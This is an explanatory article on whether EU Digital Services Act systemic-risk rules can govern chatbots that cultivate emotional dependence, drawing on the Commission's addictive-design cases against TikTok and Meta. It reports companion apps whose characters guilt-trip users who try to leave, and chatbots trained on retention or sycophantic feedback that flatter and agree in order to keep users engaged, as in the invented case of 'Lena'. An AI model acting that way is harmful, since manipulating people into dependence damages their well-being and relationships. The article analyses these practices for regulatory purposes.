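# Could platform systemic-risk law govern chatbots that cultivate emotional dependence?

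## What systemic-risk law is and what emotional dependence on a chatbot means

Systemic-risk law is the branch of platform regulation that requires providers of very large online services to identify and reduce the harm their services may do across society. The European Union's version is part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation on online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for emotional needs, find it hard to cut back, and this reliance harms their life or relationships. The DSA's drafters mostly had in mind services that spread other people's posts, videos and products, so it is an open question whether the law can also govern a chatbot that cultivates dependence in private conversation.

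The question became practical on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, made OpenAI's ChatGPT subject to the DSA's strictest duties. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's press release, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Straits Times (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, called this a first for an AI chatbot. The extra duties have not started, so the Commission has not yet judged ChatGPT under them, and it has no earlier ruling on a stand-alone chatbot to build on. The reach of the decision is also uncertain. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, leave open whether the private chat function falls under the same duties.

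Negreiro and Anaç (2026), in *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, a briefing for the European Parliament, found no EU law written for companion chatbots, which companies design or market as a friend, partner or confidant. The lack of a specific law makes the DSA more important, because general laws like it may apply to these chatbots.

### The yearly cycle

A service qualifies for designation once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission then designates it as either a very large online platform (VLOP) or a very large online search engine (VLOSE). The stricter duties start four months after the Commission notifies the provider. The designations of ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox have brought the total to 28 services.

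Next comes risk assessment. Article 34, in the text that the Council of the European Union published, requires the provider to identify and analyse the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. The first assessment is due on the day the duties begin, so OpenAI has to finish it by January 2027 and cannot merely start it then. Another follows at least once a year, and also before the provider launches any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. (A much longer memory or a more intimate voice might count, though nobody has tested this.) Article 34 lists four groups of risk:

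- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including the rights of the child;
- harm to elections, public debate and public security;
- gender-based violence, harm to minors or to public health, and serious damage to people's physical or mental well-being.

Emotional dependence fits most naturally in the last group. One example in Recital 83, part of the explanatory preamble, is interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions". The provider must weigh the severity and probability of each risk, and the preamble suggests considering how many people it could affect and how hard the damage would be to undo.

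Article 35 then requires providers to take reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures. It suggests changing the design of the service, testing and adapting algorithms, giving users more information, and adding age checks or parental controls. These suggestions are optional, so providers make the first choice of remedy, but they must also consider how each measure affects fundamental rights.

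Article 37 requires the provider to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit firm must not have sold the provider related non-audit services in the previous twelve months, and its fee must not depend on the result. The firm gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not "positive", the provider has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them.

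Under Article 40, the Commission and the national regulator in the provider's home country (for ChatGPT, Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán) can demand data and an explanation of how the algorithms work. The national regulator can also approve outside academics as vetted researchers, who then get non-public data to study systemic risks. After a request for researcher access, the provider has fifteen days to ask for changes, for instance because sharing the data would expose trade secrets.

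Article 42 requires the provider to publish its risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit report within three months of receiving the audit report, though the provider may remove confidential information. If OpenAI's first audit takes the full year, the public may not see the January 2027 assessment until the spring of 2028.

Enforcement can start at any point in the cycle. Under Recital 124 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act*, only the Commission can enforce the systemic-risk duties, with support from national authorities. The Commission can request information, inspect premises and interview people who consent. If it suspects a breach, it can open proceedings, as it has done over addictive design on TikTok. Before deciding against a company, it must send preliminary findings and give the company at least 14 days to answer. The case may end with commitments that the Commission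 makes binding, or with a non-compliance decision and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it reaches a decision.

### Why the law regulates the process

A conventional safety rule sets a limit, such as the amount of lead in a toy, and an inspector checks whether the product exceeds it. Articles 34 and 35 set no such limit on the number of dependent users or the length of a conversation. One reason appears in recital 137, which describes failures by very large services as "particularly complex to identify and address". The provider also holds much of the evidence, because it runs the experiments, keeps the logs and knows what is about to launch. Services also change faster than legislation. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings the national regulators together, defends the framework because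 it lets regulators identify harmful features flexibly as the technology develops.

The law regulates how a provider looks for risks and what it does about them, and requires the provider to keep the supporting documents for at least three years. Article 35 requires "effective" measures, so a useless measure does not comply, however carefully it is documented. A provider could breach Article 34 with a careless assessment even if no one has yet shown harm to a particular user, and harm to one user does not by itself establish a breach.

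A weakness of this approach is that the provider first describes the risk, and everything later in the cycle depends on that description. A company that defines dependence as hours of use will measure hours, limit them and hire an auditor to check the limit. There is little official guidance to prevent this. The Board's report, which covers the year to 16 February 2026, mentions concerns about AI chatbots and the mental well-being of minors, but it expressly states that it is not guidance on how to comply.

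### What counts as emotional dependence

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that people often confuse. Emotional reliance is turning to an AI for comfort or help with one's feelings, which the paper does not treat as a problem in itself. Emotional overreliance is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. For example, the user may struggle to disengage or defer to the system on important personal judgments. Relational harm is the result, such as lasting distress or withdrawal from other people. Emotional dependence, as defined at the outset, requires both reliance that is hard to reduce and relational harm.

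The separation makes a large difference to any count. In donated conversations from 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, Nguyen and colleagues found behaviours related to overreliance in 63.2% of conversations and observable harm in 10.5%. A regulator who took the first figure for the second would overstate the visible harm about six times over. (The true amount could still be higher than 10.5%, since much harm would never show up in a transcript.)

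Heavy use is also different from emotional dependence. A programmer may keep a chatbot open for nine hours a day and feel only annoyance about a deadline when it goes offline. Time is easy to log, but *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants' accounts of their own behaviour did not match time-based measures of dependence. Questionnaires can also fail to separate the two. The programmer might well agree with one item in that study, "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". The scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) comes closer to measuring emotional dependence with the item "I feel this AI plays an indispensable role in my emotional life".

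Attachment alone does not show dependence either, since people can be fond of a chatbot, or even describe themselves as in love with it, while keeping their friends, their sleep and their own judgment. Researchers disagree about where the warning signs begin. Nguyen and colleagues include sharing one's private life among their 14 behaviours, and it was the most frequent, at over a third of all instances. Under the stricter classification rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, even deep disclosure counts as attachment only if the user also depends emotionally on the replies or uses the language of a relationship. The stricter rule seems better for legal purposes. People tell doctors and diaries very private things without depending on either, and a provider that treated every such disclosure as a warning sign would have reason to make its chatbot cold to people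 who need help.

Clinical addiction is an even narrower and less settled concept. According to *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), chatbot addiction has no consensus definition, and most researchers borrow one from work on behavioural addiction or social media. Nguyen and colleagues warn that no single behaviour on their list establishes clinical dependence. The DSA does not seem to require a diagnosis. Its preamble gives "behavioural addictions" as an example, but Article 34 itself refers to serious consequences for well-being, which a user can suffer without meeting any clinical test.

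### How a chatbot can cultivate dependence

Some of the causes of dependence lie in the chatbot's replies, which come at once, at any hour, and are usually warm and often in agreement with the user. *The AI Genie Phenomenon* lists empathetic and agreeable responses, along with notifications, among the features that may encourage addictive use. A chatbot that stores what a user wrote last week can also begin the next conversation by asking about it, as a friend would. A constant persona, with the same name, voice and manner each time, gives the user one particular character to become attached to.

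Companion apps go further. The AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a Trinity College Dublin study of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, counted 171 instances of design that gave the software human traits such as feelings, memories or a personal history. Replika keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did while the user was away. Three of the apps score the relationship, and a higher score unlocks features such as more intimacy. When users tried to leave, especially when they wrote that they would stop using the app, the characters often gave hurt or confused replies and asked them to justify leaving.

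Training is the less visible cause. Developers commonly refine a language model with human feedback. People rate or compare its replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. If raters prefer sympathy to contradiction, the model becomes more sympathetic and less contradictory with everyone, including people who would be better off hearing an objection. Nguyen and colleagues note that such training can create incentives to shape what users believe. A developer could also train directly on retention, rewarding the model when a conversation runs long or the user comes back the next day. The model would then drift towards whatever keeps people talking, even if nobody at the company had decided to use guilt or flattery.

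A chatbot can come to foster emotional dependence in two ways. One is deliberate engagement optimisation, where a company designs or trains the service to increase how often, how long or how intensely people use it. The other is a side effect of making a pleasant assistant, when some users come to need the pleasantness. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. The AI Accountability Lab treats the presence of known manipulative patterns as sufficient evidence of the designers' intent, though it concedes that it is difficult to confirm how far the patterns work. The inference from pattern to intent is fairly strong for a relationship score that unlocks intimacy, since it is hard to see another purpose for it, but much weaker for a kind tone of voice, which most users would want anyway.

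Under the DSA, intent matters less for identifying a systemic risk than for fining a company. Article 34 covers risks from a service's functioning and use as well as its design, and recital 81, on children's rights, refers to interfaces that exploit minors' weaknesses "intentionally or unintentionally". A side effect can therefore be a systemic risk, but a fine for breaking the rules requires intention or negligence. The remedy will probably also differ between intended and unintended dependence. A company can drop a retention target without most users noticing, but it cannot make its model less agreeable without changing something many of them like.

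### A feed and a conversation

The DSA's drafters were familiar with compulsive use of social media feeds. A feed's recommender system is software that selects content made by other people, based on what it predicts will hold a given user's attention. Features such as autoplay and infinite scroll remove the natural places to stop. The European Board for Digital Services links recommenders built to maximise engagement with "compulsive or addiction-like use". A chatbot, by contrast, generates its own replies for one person, in an exchange that nobody else sees.

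Lena, an invented user, is 24 and has moved to a new city for work. In the autumn she spends three hours most evenings on a video feed. She lingers on clips about loneliness, so the recommender shows her more of them. Strangers made these clips, and thousands of other people are watching them too.

In November Lena starts using a chatbot to draft emails to her manager, and one night she adds that she is homesick. The chatbot replies kindly, and the next evening it asks how the call with her sister went. By January she tells it about every quarrel before she speaks to anyone involved, and its replies nearly always support her version. When she types that she ought to sleep, it answers that the evenings are its favourite part of the day. By March she has stopped returning her sister's calls, and she has tried twice to quit the chatbot and failed. She spends about an hour a day on it, far less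 than she spent on the feed.

The November conversations are ordinary reliance. By January the deference looks like overreliance, and by March there is harm and a failed attempt to stop, which makes it dependence. A measure based on hours would have flagged the feed. A check of individual replies would have found very little, because hardly any of them is objectionable on its own. Nguyen and colleagues criticise current safety testing of language models because it mostly scores single responses, while risks of this sort build up over many that look harmless.

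The two services also differ in what a regulator can ask the provider to change and what outsiders can observe. The feed's provider can switch off autoplay or retune the recommender without changing the clips. The chatbot's replies are both the content and the feature that draws Lena back, and the provider's own model writes them. Outsiders can learn something about a feed by opening test accounts and recording what appears. A test account on a chatbot shows how the model responds to the tester, but the record of Lena's five months of conversations exists only in her own history and the provider's logs. Nguyen and colleagues could study real conversations because users shared them, but only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to do so.

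The DSA's wording could cover this kind of service. Article 34 requires providers to consider their recommender systems "and any other relevant algorithmic system", which seems to include conversational models. But the preamble's examples are mostly about amplification, fake accounts and the rapid spread of content to the public, none of which played a part in Lena's case.

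## How the European Commission has pursued addictive design

The DSA neither defines nor explicitly prohibits "addictive design", as the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes. The term usually refers to features that encourage compulsive use, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and engagement-based recommendations. The European Commission has acted against such features under the general duties in Articles 34 and 35, arguing that a company assessed the risk of compulsive use badly, or not at all, and then did too little to reduce it. OpenAI will have the same duties for ChatGPT from January 2027, so these cases are the best available guide to how the Commission might treat a chatbot that people come to depend on.

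The Commission has not yet made a final decision that any company broke the DSA through addictive design, and no court has ruled on whether such design can breach it. The Commission closed one case, over TikTok Lite, by accepting binding promises from the company. It has also issued three sets of preliminary findings, two against TikTok and one against Meta, which state its provisional view that the companies broke the law. It has opened an investigation into the online retailer Shein.

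### TikTok Lite, 2024

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a low-bandwidth version of its app, in France and Spain. It included a programme that rewarded users over 18 for using the app. They earned points for "tasks" such as watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers, gift cards or TikTok's currency for tipping creators (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*).

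The Commission's main complaint was that TikTok had not sent the risk assessment that the DSA requires before a launch of this importance. The Commission extended the deadline but still did not receive it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). On 22 April, the Commission opened formal proceedings because it suspected that TikTok had neither assessed the programme's addictive effect nor taken effective measures against it. Although the programme was for adults, the Commission was especially worried about minors, who may be more sensitive to such rewards.

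The Commission also announced that it intended to suspend the rewards across the EU while it looked into their safety. TikTok had until 24 April to object (CDE Almería, *European Commission initiates second formal procedure against TikTok*), and that day it suspended the programme itself. It later offered to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch any other programme that would circumvent the withdrawal. On 5 August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission made both commitments binding under Article 71 and closed it (*TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). Breaking either commitment would automatically breach the DSA, so the Commission could fine TikTok without first showing that the rewards were harmful.

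The case ended quickly but settled very little about the law. TikTok made the commitments without conceding a breach, according to ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*. The Commission wrote that the programme "may stimulate addictive behaviour" and never had to prove that it did. The circumstances were also unusually favourable to the regulator. TikTok had produced no assessment, so the Commission did not have to argue that one was inadequate, and TikTok could give up a new feature in two countries without losing much. For its main app, TikTok had produced an assessment and had more to lose from changes.

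### TikTok's scroll, autoplay and notifications

The Commission had already opened a wider investigation into TikTok on 19 February 2024, two months before the launch of Lite. On 6 February 2026, it issued preliminary findings on addictive design, which concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system.

In its press release *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission said that these features constantly "reward" users with new videos, which feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode". It said research shows that this may lead to compulsive behaviour and reduce self-control. It alleged that TikTok had not adequately assessed how the features could harm users' physical and mental well-being, including that of minors and vulnerable adults.

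The Commission's most specific allegation was that TikTok had disregarded possible signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. Both measures are more informative than total daily use. A teenager who watches for two hours on a Saturday afternoon may be enjoying it, while one who opens the app forty times a day, or watches at two in the morning before school, may find it hard to stop.

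Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that TikTok was "by far" the platform that 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU used most after midnight, and that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on it (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings*). These numbers show heavy use, some of it very late, but they do not show that the use is compulsive or that the design caused it, since a very popular app would probably come first at most hours of the day. The allegation about risk assessment is narrower, and the Commission only has to show that a careful assessment would have examined such data and that TikTok's did not.

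The Commission considered TikTok's existing mitigation tools too weak. The screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and added little friction, and parents needed extra time and skill to set up the parental controls. Both kinds of tool leave the design unchanged and rely on users or parents to resist it. If the Commission is right that the design weakens users' self-control, a reminder they can swipe away depends on the same self-control that the design has weakened.

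The Commission therefore said TikTok needed to change the "basic design" of its service. It suggested disabling features such as infinite scroll over time, adding effective screen-time breaks (including at night) and adapting the recommender system. These were examples, so TikTok could in principle propose other changes.

For evidence, the Commission used TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, the company's answers to its questions, published research, and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. Outsiders can't easily judge how strong this evidence is. When *Just One More Video…* (Lievens, Shala and Verdoodt, 2026) appeared on Verfassungsblog in March, the Commission had released only a summary and had not yet published a redacted version of the findings.

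### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

On 6 November 2026 the Commission issued further preliminary findings in the same proceedings, about a different harm. They concerned which videos the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommendations, keeps showing people, whereas the February findings concerned features that keep people watching regardless of content.

*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explained that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. For example, if someone unhappy with their weight lingers on a video about dieting, the recommender counts this as interest and shows another, which they also watch, and so on. The Commission calls this a "rabbit hole" and considers it potentially harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Even a deliberate "like" can lead to unwanted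 recommendations. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) pointed out that some people like a video because they think its subject deserves attention, without wanting to see more of it themselves.

Investigators deliberately looked at videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's own rules. Psychiatrists, psychologists and system-design specialists helped them go through roughly 20,000 videos, according to a briefing by EU officials reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). The officials mentioned trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". Any one of these videos can look harmless, but officials argued that watching hundreds or thousands in a row damages people's mental well-being. This is the part of the TikTok case that most resembles a long conversation with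 a chatbot, where hardly any single reply would look objectionable.

One official told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model" built primarily on engagement. Officials also said that EU regulators had never before directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform. They said they had not needed the exact algorithm because they had learned enough from TikTok's internal documents and data and from their own tests. They keep the test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which is sensible but prevents independent researchers from checking the methods, though TikTok has the right to examine and challenge the evidence.

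The Commission accepted that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own assessments, but alleged that it had not analysed them properly. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined the assessment that TikTok published for 2025. In it, TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when every video follows the rules, and calls this risk "Concentrated Content". But it puts the risk into a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", together with extended use, social comparison and, for minors, dangerous challenges. The whole category gets a single set of ratings: medium-high severity, a "likely" probability, and an overall risk of medium-high before mitigation and medium afterwards.

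Because TikTok gives one rating to so many things, a reader cannot tell how likely or how serious it thinks rabbit holes are, for minors or for adults. Isola also found little information about what users see after a first video on a sensitive subject. TikTok could have reported how often similar videos follow, whether they become more extreme, and whether such sequences keep people on the app longer.

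TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", an attempt to keep its models from recommending a series of similar videos on themes that may become a problem through repetition. The Commission provisionally considers this inadequate. Officials said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. According to a summary by the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, the Commission's explanation is that the algorithm gives viewing time and interactions more weight than what users say they want.

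The published evidence for dispersion is weak too. TikTok supports its "medium" rating partly with figures on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola noted, dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so removals cannot show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also reports how many people adopt the tools that users control, but not what effect those tools have. The company may well have better evidence. Martin cited a Bloomberg report that TikTok had withheld design changes meant to reduce repeated exposure from a control group of about 10% of its users, which would let it compare what the two groups saw.

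The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, and make the controls more accessible (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It also wants TikTok to test the algorithm regularly, though the Commission's press release did not describe the tests. Dropping viewing time would probably change the product more than a screen-time break would, because TikTok would have to rely much more on explicit preferences, which many users never provide.

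### Meta, Shein and the state of the cases

On 10 July 2026, between the two TikTok announcements, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over Instagram and Facebook. It objected to the same four features and again used the phrase "autopilot mode". In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it alleged that Meta had disregarded available information about minors' use at night and had failed to consider how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive or compulsive use.

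The Commission went a little further in its criticism of Meta's safeguards than in its criticism of TikTok's. Meta switches on some time-management tools by default for teenagers, but the Commission found that users could easily dismiss those too. It also doubted the value of tips and links to mental health resources on a separate "safety centre" page. It proposed that Meta disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented".

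A Meta spokesperson said the findings did not accurately reflect "the significant steps we've taken to protect teens", according to a report republished in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission issues preliminary finding* (2026). A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Instagram and Facebook has not yet produced preliminary findings.

The Shein case is at an earlier stage. The Commission opened proceedings on 17 February 2026 over several matters, including the points and rewards that Shein gives shoppers for engagement (*Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case is the closest parallel to TikTok Lite, and it suggests that the Commission sees addictive design as a problem beyond social media. In April, Hayes Solicitors' *EU Regulators Turn Up the Heat on Shein* (2026) noted that the Commission had issued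 no findings or penalties and had no deadline for finishing.

| Case | Proceedings opened | Latest reported step, to early December 2026 | Final decision on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | 22 April 2024 | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024; case closed | None |
| TikTok, addictive features | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary findings, 6 February 2026 | None yet |
| TikTok, rabbit holes | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary findings, 6 November 2026 | None yet |
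| Meta, addictive features | 16 May 2024 | Preliminary findings, 10 July 2026 | None yet |
| Meta, rabbit holes | 16 May 2024 | Investigation open | None yet |
| Shein, points and rewards | 17 February 2026 | Investigation open | None yet |

Final decisions may take a long time, and appeals could add years. The Commission took about seventeen months from preliminary findings to a final decision against the social network X, which it fined €120 million in December 2025 over transparency failures. At the same pace, it would decide the February case against TikTok in the summer of 2027, the Meta case at the end of that year and the rabbit-hole case in the spring of 2028.

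A settlement could be much quicker. The Commission published preliminary findings on TikTok's advertising transparency in May 2025 and accepted binding commitments that December, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. But publishing better information about advertisements is easier for a company than rebuilding its feed.

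The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie criticised the Commission for leaving users exposed in the meantime, when it could order interim measures, as it threatened to do over TikTok Lite. It put the maximum fine at roughly €10 billion, based on the turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. This is an estimate because ByteDance does not publish its global revenue.

### TikTok's defence and the problem of legality

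TikTok rejects both sets of findings. In February its spokesperson called them a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them "through every means available" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November the company said the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted the platform's architecture. The company added that it gives people "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

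These statements are short, but TikTok has a better case here than it had over Lite. This time it did assess the risks, and it has screen-time tools, parental controls, dispersion and a "not interested" button. The dispute is about whether these efforts were good enough, and the DSA does not specify which indicators an assessment must include or how much repetition is too much. TikTok can also argue that people spend time on the app because they like it. Edward Taelman, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, told Daher that the Commission was effectively asking TikTok to design a less "attractive" app. The Commission cannot use hours of use to tell an attractive product from an addictive one, so it needs a more convincing test.

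Julian Morgan raised a more fundamental objection in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), published four days after the Meta findings. Under the principle of legality, a public authority may punish someone only for breaking a rule that was clear, precise and foreseeable when they acted. The DSA does not mention infinite scroll, autoplay or engagement optimisation. Its duty to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" is much less specific than a requirement that autoplay be off by default, and a company could reasonably say that it had no way to work out that requirement in advance. Morgan thinks the principle matters especially here because the theory of harm is new and the Commission acts as investigator, prosecutor and something close to judge.

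The Commission could have prevented this problem by using Article 35(3), which allows it to hold a public consultation and then issue guidelines on how to reduce specific risks. It has issued guidelines on protecting minors under Article 28, but none on addictive design under Article 35. Case law has not clarified the rule either. In a 2025 judgment on Amazon, the EU's General Court treated systemic risk as large-scale risk to society and declined to adopt measurable criteria like those financial regulators use. Morgan expects the lack of guidance to be decisive if the cases reach court, because judges will ask whether the rule was clear at the time, not whether the harm is real.

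Morgan also suspects that the Commission does not need to win in court. Preliminary findings immediately propose a specific redesign and give the company a reason to offer commitments, which would spare it years of litigation. The Commission could then claim a success without any court having tested whether it was entitled to ask for the redesign. It would also be seen disciplining large technology companies while the public is paying attention. Morgan calls the evidence on compulsive use substantive and action overdue, but argues that the Commission should have written the rules openly before enforcing them.

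Lievens, Shala and Verdoodt argue that addictive features fall within two of the risk categories in Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, fundamental rights and well-being, and that recitals 81 and 83 confirm this. Article 35 lists changes to a service's design and recommender system among the possible measures for reducing risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on Article 28 are much more specific. They advise platforms to turn off autoplay and push notifications for minors by default and not to expose minors to endless scrolling, and they encourage platforms to protect adults in the same way.

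After the July 2025 guidelines, TikTok and Meta can hardly claim they lacked warning about teenagers. But the guidelines came well over a year after both investigations began, and where adults are concerned, they only encourage platforms to act. The legality objection is therefore strongest for adult users and for the period before the guidelines. This could matter a lot for chatbots, since many dependent users are likely to be adults.

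The objection affects some parts of the Commission's case more than others. Article 34 expressly requires providers to consider how their recommender systems influence systemic risks, so TikTok could have foreseen that it had to study what its feed shows people after a first sad video. The allegation that TikTok left out obvious indicators does not depend on a legal definition of addiction. The objection is stronger against the specific redesigns, especially if the Commission goes from suggesting them to requiring them.

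TikTok and the Commission could each cite the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, to support their reading of the DSA. The Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, and officials told Martin that the rabbit-hole case was a "scene setter" for it. TikTok could argue that the new rule would be unnecessary if the DSA already contained it. The Commission could reply that the Act would only spell out, for children, what the DSA's general duty already implies. Until a court decides, companies will not know how much redesign Articles 34 and 35 can require.

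### The argument the cases share

The Commission makes much the same argument each time, and not only about addictive design. On 3 December 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it used the same two parts, poor assessment and weak mitigation, against scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. For addictive design, anyone could apply the argument to another product in four steps:

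1. Pick out a design feature and explain how it could lead to compulsive use or otherwise damage well-being. The individual videos, messages or offers may all be legal and look harmless.
2. Check whether the provider assessed that feature, before launch if it was new and likely to have a critical impact. A good assessment looks for signs that users are losing control, such as use late at night or constant reopening of the app, though a chatbot would need some different signs.
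3. Find out whether the existing safeguards change what users do or see. It is not enough that many people switch a tool on, and a tool that users can easily dismiss, or that depends on parents' time and skill, is probably too weak.
4. Propose a change to the design that deals with the cause, such as turning the feature off by default or removing the signal that drives it.

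## Deciding whether a chatbot is covered

The Commission can bring a case like those against TikTok and Meta only against a service it has designated. To be designated, a chatbot must be an intermediary service, be either an online platform or an online search engine, and average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. None of these conditions depends on how the chatbot affects people, so a companion app with 200,000 users does not qualify even if it seriously harms half of them.

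### The three conditions

Article 2 limits the whole DSA to intermediary services, and Article 3 lists three kinds. The first transmits users' information, as an internet provider does. The second keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission. The third, hosting, stores information that users provide, at their request, and is the only kind that comes close to describing a chatbot.

Chatbots are hard to classify as hosting services because users ask for information but the provider's model writes the replies. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, report that Hacker and colleagues rejected the hosting label for this reason in 2023. Lorente and Gardhouse respond that the user's half of the conversation is enough for the label to apply. People write prompts, expect to find them in their history and return to the same conversation days later, so they implicitly ask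 the provider to store what they wrote. This argument is fairly convincing for a chatbot that keeps a history, but less so for one that deletes everything when the window closes.

Conventional search engines are also hard to classify. Article 3 defines an online search engine as an intermediary service but does not say which of the three kinds it is, and scholars still disagree. The Commission designated Google Search and Bing anyway, so a chatbot that counts as a search engine is unlikely to fall outside the law on this ground.

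The next condition is harder for chatbots to meet. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes users' information available to the public at their request. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, "the public" means a potentially unlimited number of people, and a private conversation with a chatbot reaches no one but the user. Users can share a ChatGPT conversation through a link, but Lorente and Gardhouse think this does not meet the condition either, because the shared conversations do not appear in a public directory.

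They reach a different conclusion about custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and can publish for any registered user. Because of them, they classify ChatGPT as part search engine and part online platform. OpenAI could reply that custom GPTs fall under the exemption in Article 3 for minor functions that cannot technically work without the main service. The preamble gives a newspaper's comments section as an example.

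An online search engine lets users search, in principle, all websites with queries on any subject. It can return results in "any format in which information related to the requested content can be ...". A chatbot that searches the web fits this wording much better than the definition of a platform.

The last condition is the number of users, averaged over six months, with each person counted once where possible. For a search engine, a user is someone who has submitted a query and seen information "indexed and presented" on the service. Providers must publish their numbers every six months, but the Commission may rely on other information to designate a service, even if its provider publishes nothing, provided it gives the company ten working days to comment. A service loses its designation only after a full year below the threshold.

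The Commission considered whether these rules suit AI in *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), a review required by the DSA. It concluded that AI systems could be platforms or search engines, and that the current definitions could accommodate new technology. It said it might have to revisit that conclusion in its next evaluation, due by November 2027, partly because of generative AI.

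### How ChatGPT became a search engine

ChatGPT passed the user threshold long before the Commission designated it. Its search function grew from 11.2 million monthly EU users in October 2024 to 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025 (The Decoder, *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*). The next figure, published in October 2025, was 120.4 million (Agence Europe, *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*). In April 2026 OpenAI reported about 159 million, and the Commission was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*).

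When the Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August, the current figure was, more exactly, 159.1 million, about 3.5 times the threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page now gives 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, more than four times the threshold. All these figures count only people who use the search function. ChatGPT's total EU audience must be larger, but the page gives no figure for it.

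The delay came from the question of how to classify ChatGPT. Slaughter and May (2026) describe an ongoing debate over whether a generative assistant counts as a search engine under a law that predates mainstream conversational AI. The European Commission answered in two sentences of its press release that ChatGPT can respond to prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine.

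The case for this reading is that the DSA defines a search engine by what it does. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) points out that Article 3 does not require links, so a paragraph of prose can be a search result. EU legislators also considered such a case in the AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI systems. Its recital 119 covers a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results into a single answer.

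ChatGPT also resembles a search engine in practice. Lorente and Gardhouse note that it draws on outside search providers, that publishers can opt out the same way they do with Google, and that users can make it their browser's default search. Some websites are missing from its results, but the words "in principle" in the legal definition allow for that, and Google also indexes only a fraction of the web.

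Under Article 33, designation depends on the type of service and its number of users. The provider assesses systemic risks afterwards, under Article 34. This makes Verfassungsblog's additional argument weaker, because it assumes that designation depends on systemic risk and so counts ChatGPT's effect on publishers' income in favour of designation.

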